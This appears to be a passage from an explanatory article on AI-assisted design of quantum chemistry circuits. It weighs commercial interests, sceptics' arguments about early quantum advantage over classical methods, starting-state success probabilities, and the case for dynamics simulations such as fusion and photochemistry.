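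Crichigno and Flammia used Claude both to run the competing agents and to write the checking programs, so the agents and the programs could miss the same errors. Their tests against solved cases and deliberately broken circuits reduce this risk. Lahiri and Marquardt, who list only a Max Planck institute and a university as affiliations, have the least obvious commercial interest.

Commercial interest does not make the circuits wrong. Google's proofs are public, and Gu and colleagues have published their code and tests, so a competitor could look for mistakes. Commercial interest matters more for choices that no program can check, such as which baseline to use, which problem to choose and what to say about timing. Google's record on baselines is mixed, since it used an updated estimate for P450 but an outdated one for arcsine.

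### The case against early quantum chemistry

Sceptics can accept all of Google's proofs and still doubt that quantum computers will be useful for chemistry soon. Their best argument is that calculations small enough for the first capable quantum computers tend to be small enough for ordinary computers too. The obvious example is P450, which ordinary computers have probably solved already.

A quantum circuit designed today will also have to beat the methods that ordinary computers use in the 2030s, and AI may improve those methods faster than it improves quantum ones. Shirobokov and colleagues themselves say that language models are rapidly advancing ordinary algorithms, and that quantum computing has lagged behind because its programs are so hard to check. By contrast, an agent working on an ordinary chemistry program can run it on a real molecule the same afternoon.

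The need for a good starting state could also become a serious problem in calculating the energies of molecules larger than the P450 model. If a large molecule consists of ten loosely connected parts, and the starting state has a 90% chance of being right for each part independently, the chance of it being right for all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 parts it is about 0.5%, so researchers would need around 200 runs on average. They could prepare a better starting state on an ordinary computer, but the better that state is, the closer the ordinary computer already is to the answer.

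The best reply is to choose problems about how particles move, such as the fusion and photochemistry simulations, which ordinary computers can't feasibly do exactly. These simulations start from a state that researchers can prepare and follow what happens next, so they don't have to find a lowest-energy state. Quantum computers have their clearest advantage in this kind of simulation.

The US Department of Energy's *Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI* is optimistic. It refers to "strong evidence" that quantum computers will solve important scientific problems beyond the limits of ordinary supercomputers and AI, and it lists fusion, materials and chemistry among the fields that would benefit. But it doesn't name particular calculations, which are what the dispute is about.

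The reply is more convincing for quantum chemistry in the long run than for its early years. The fusion and photochemistry circuits need much larger machines than the P450 circuit. An exact simulation may also not be useful if the approximate methods turn out to be accurate enough for the people who use them.

So far, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the first machines. To change that, researchers would need a useful problem about as small as the P450 problem that ordinary computers can't solve. The 28-electron version of the fusion problem might qualify.
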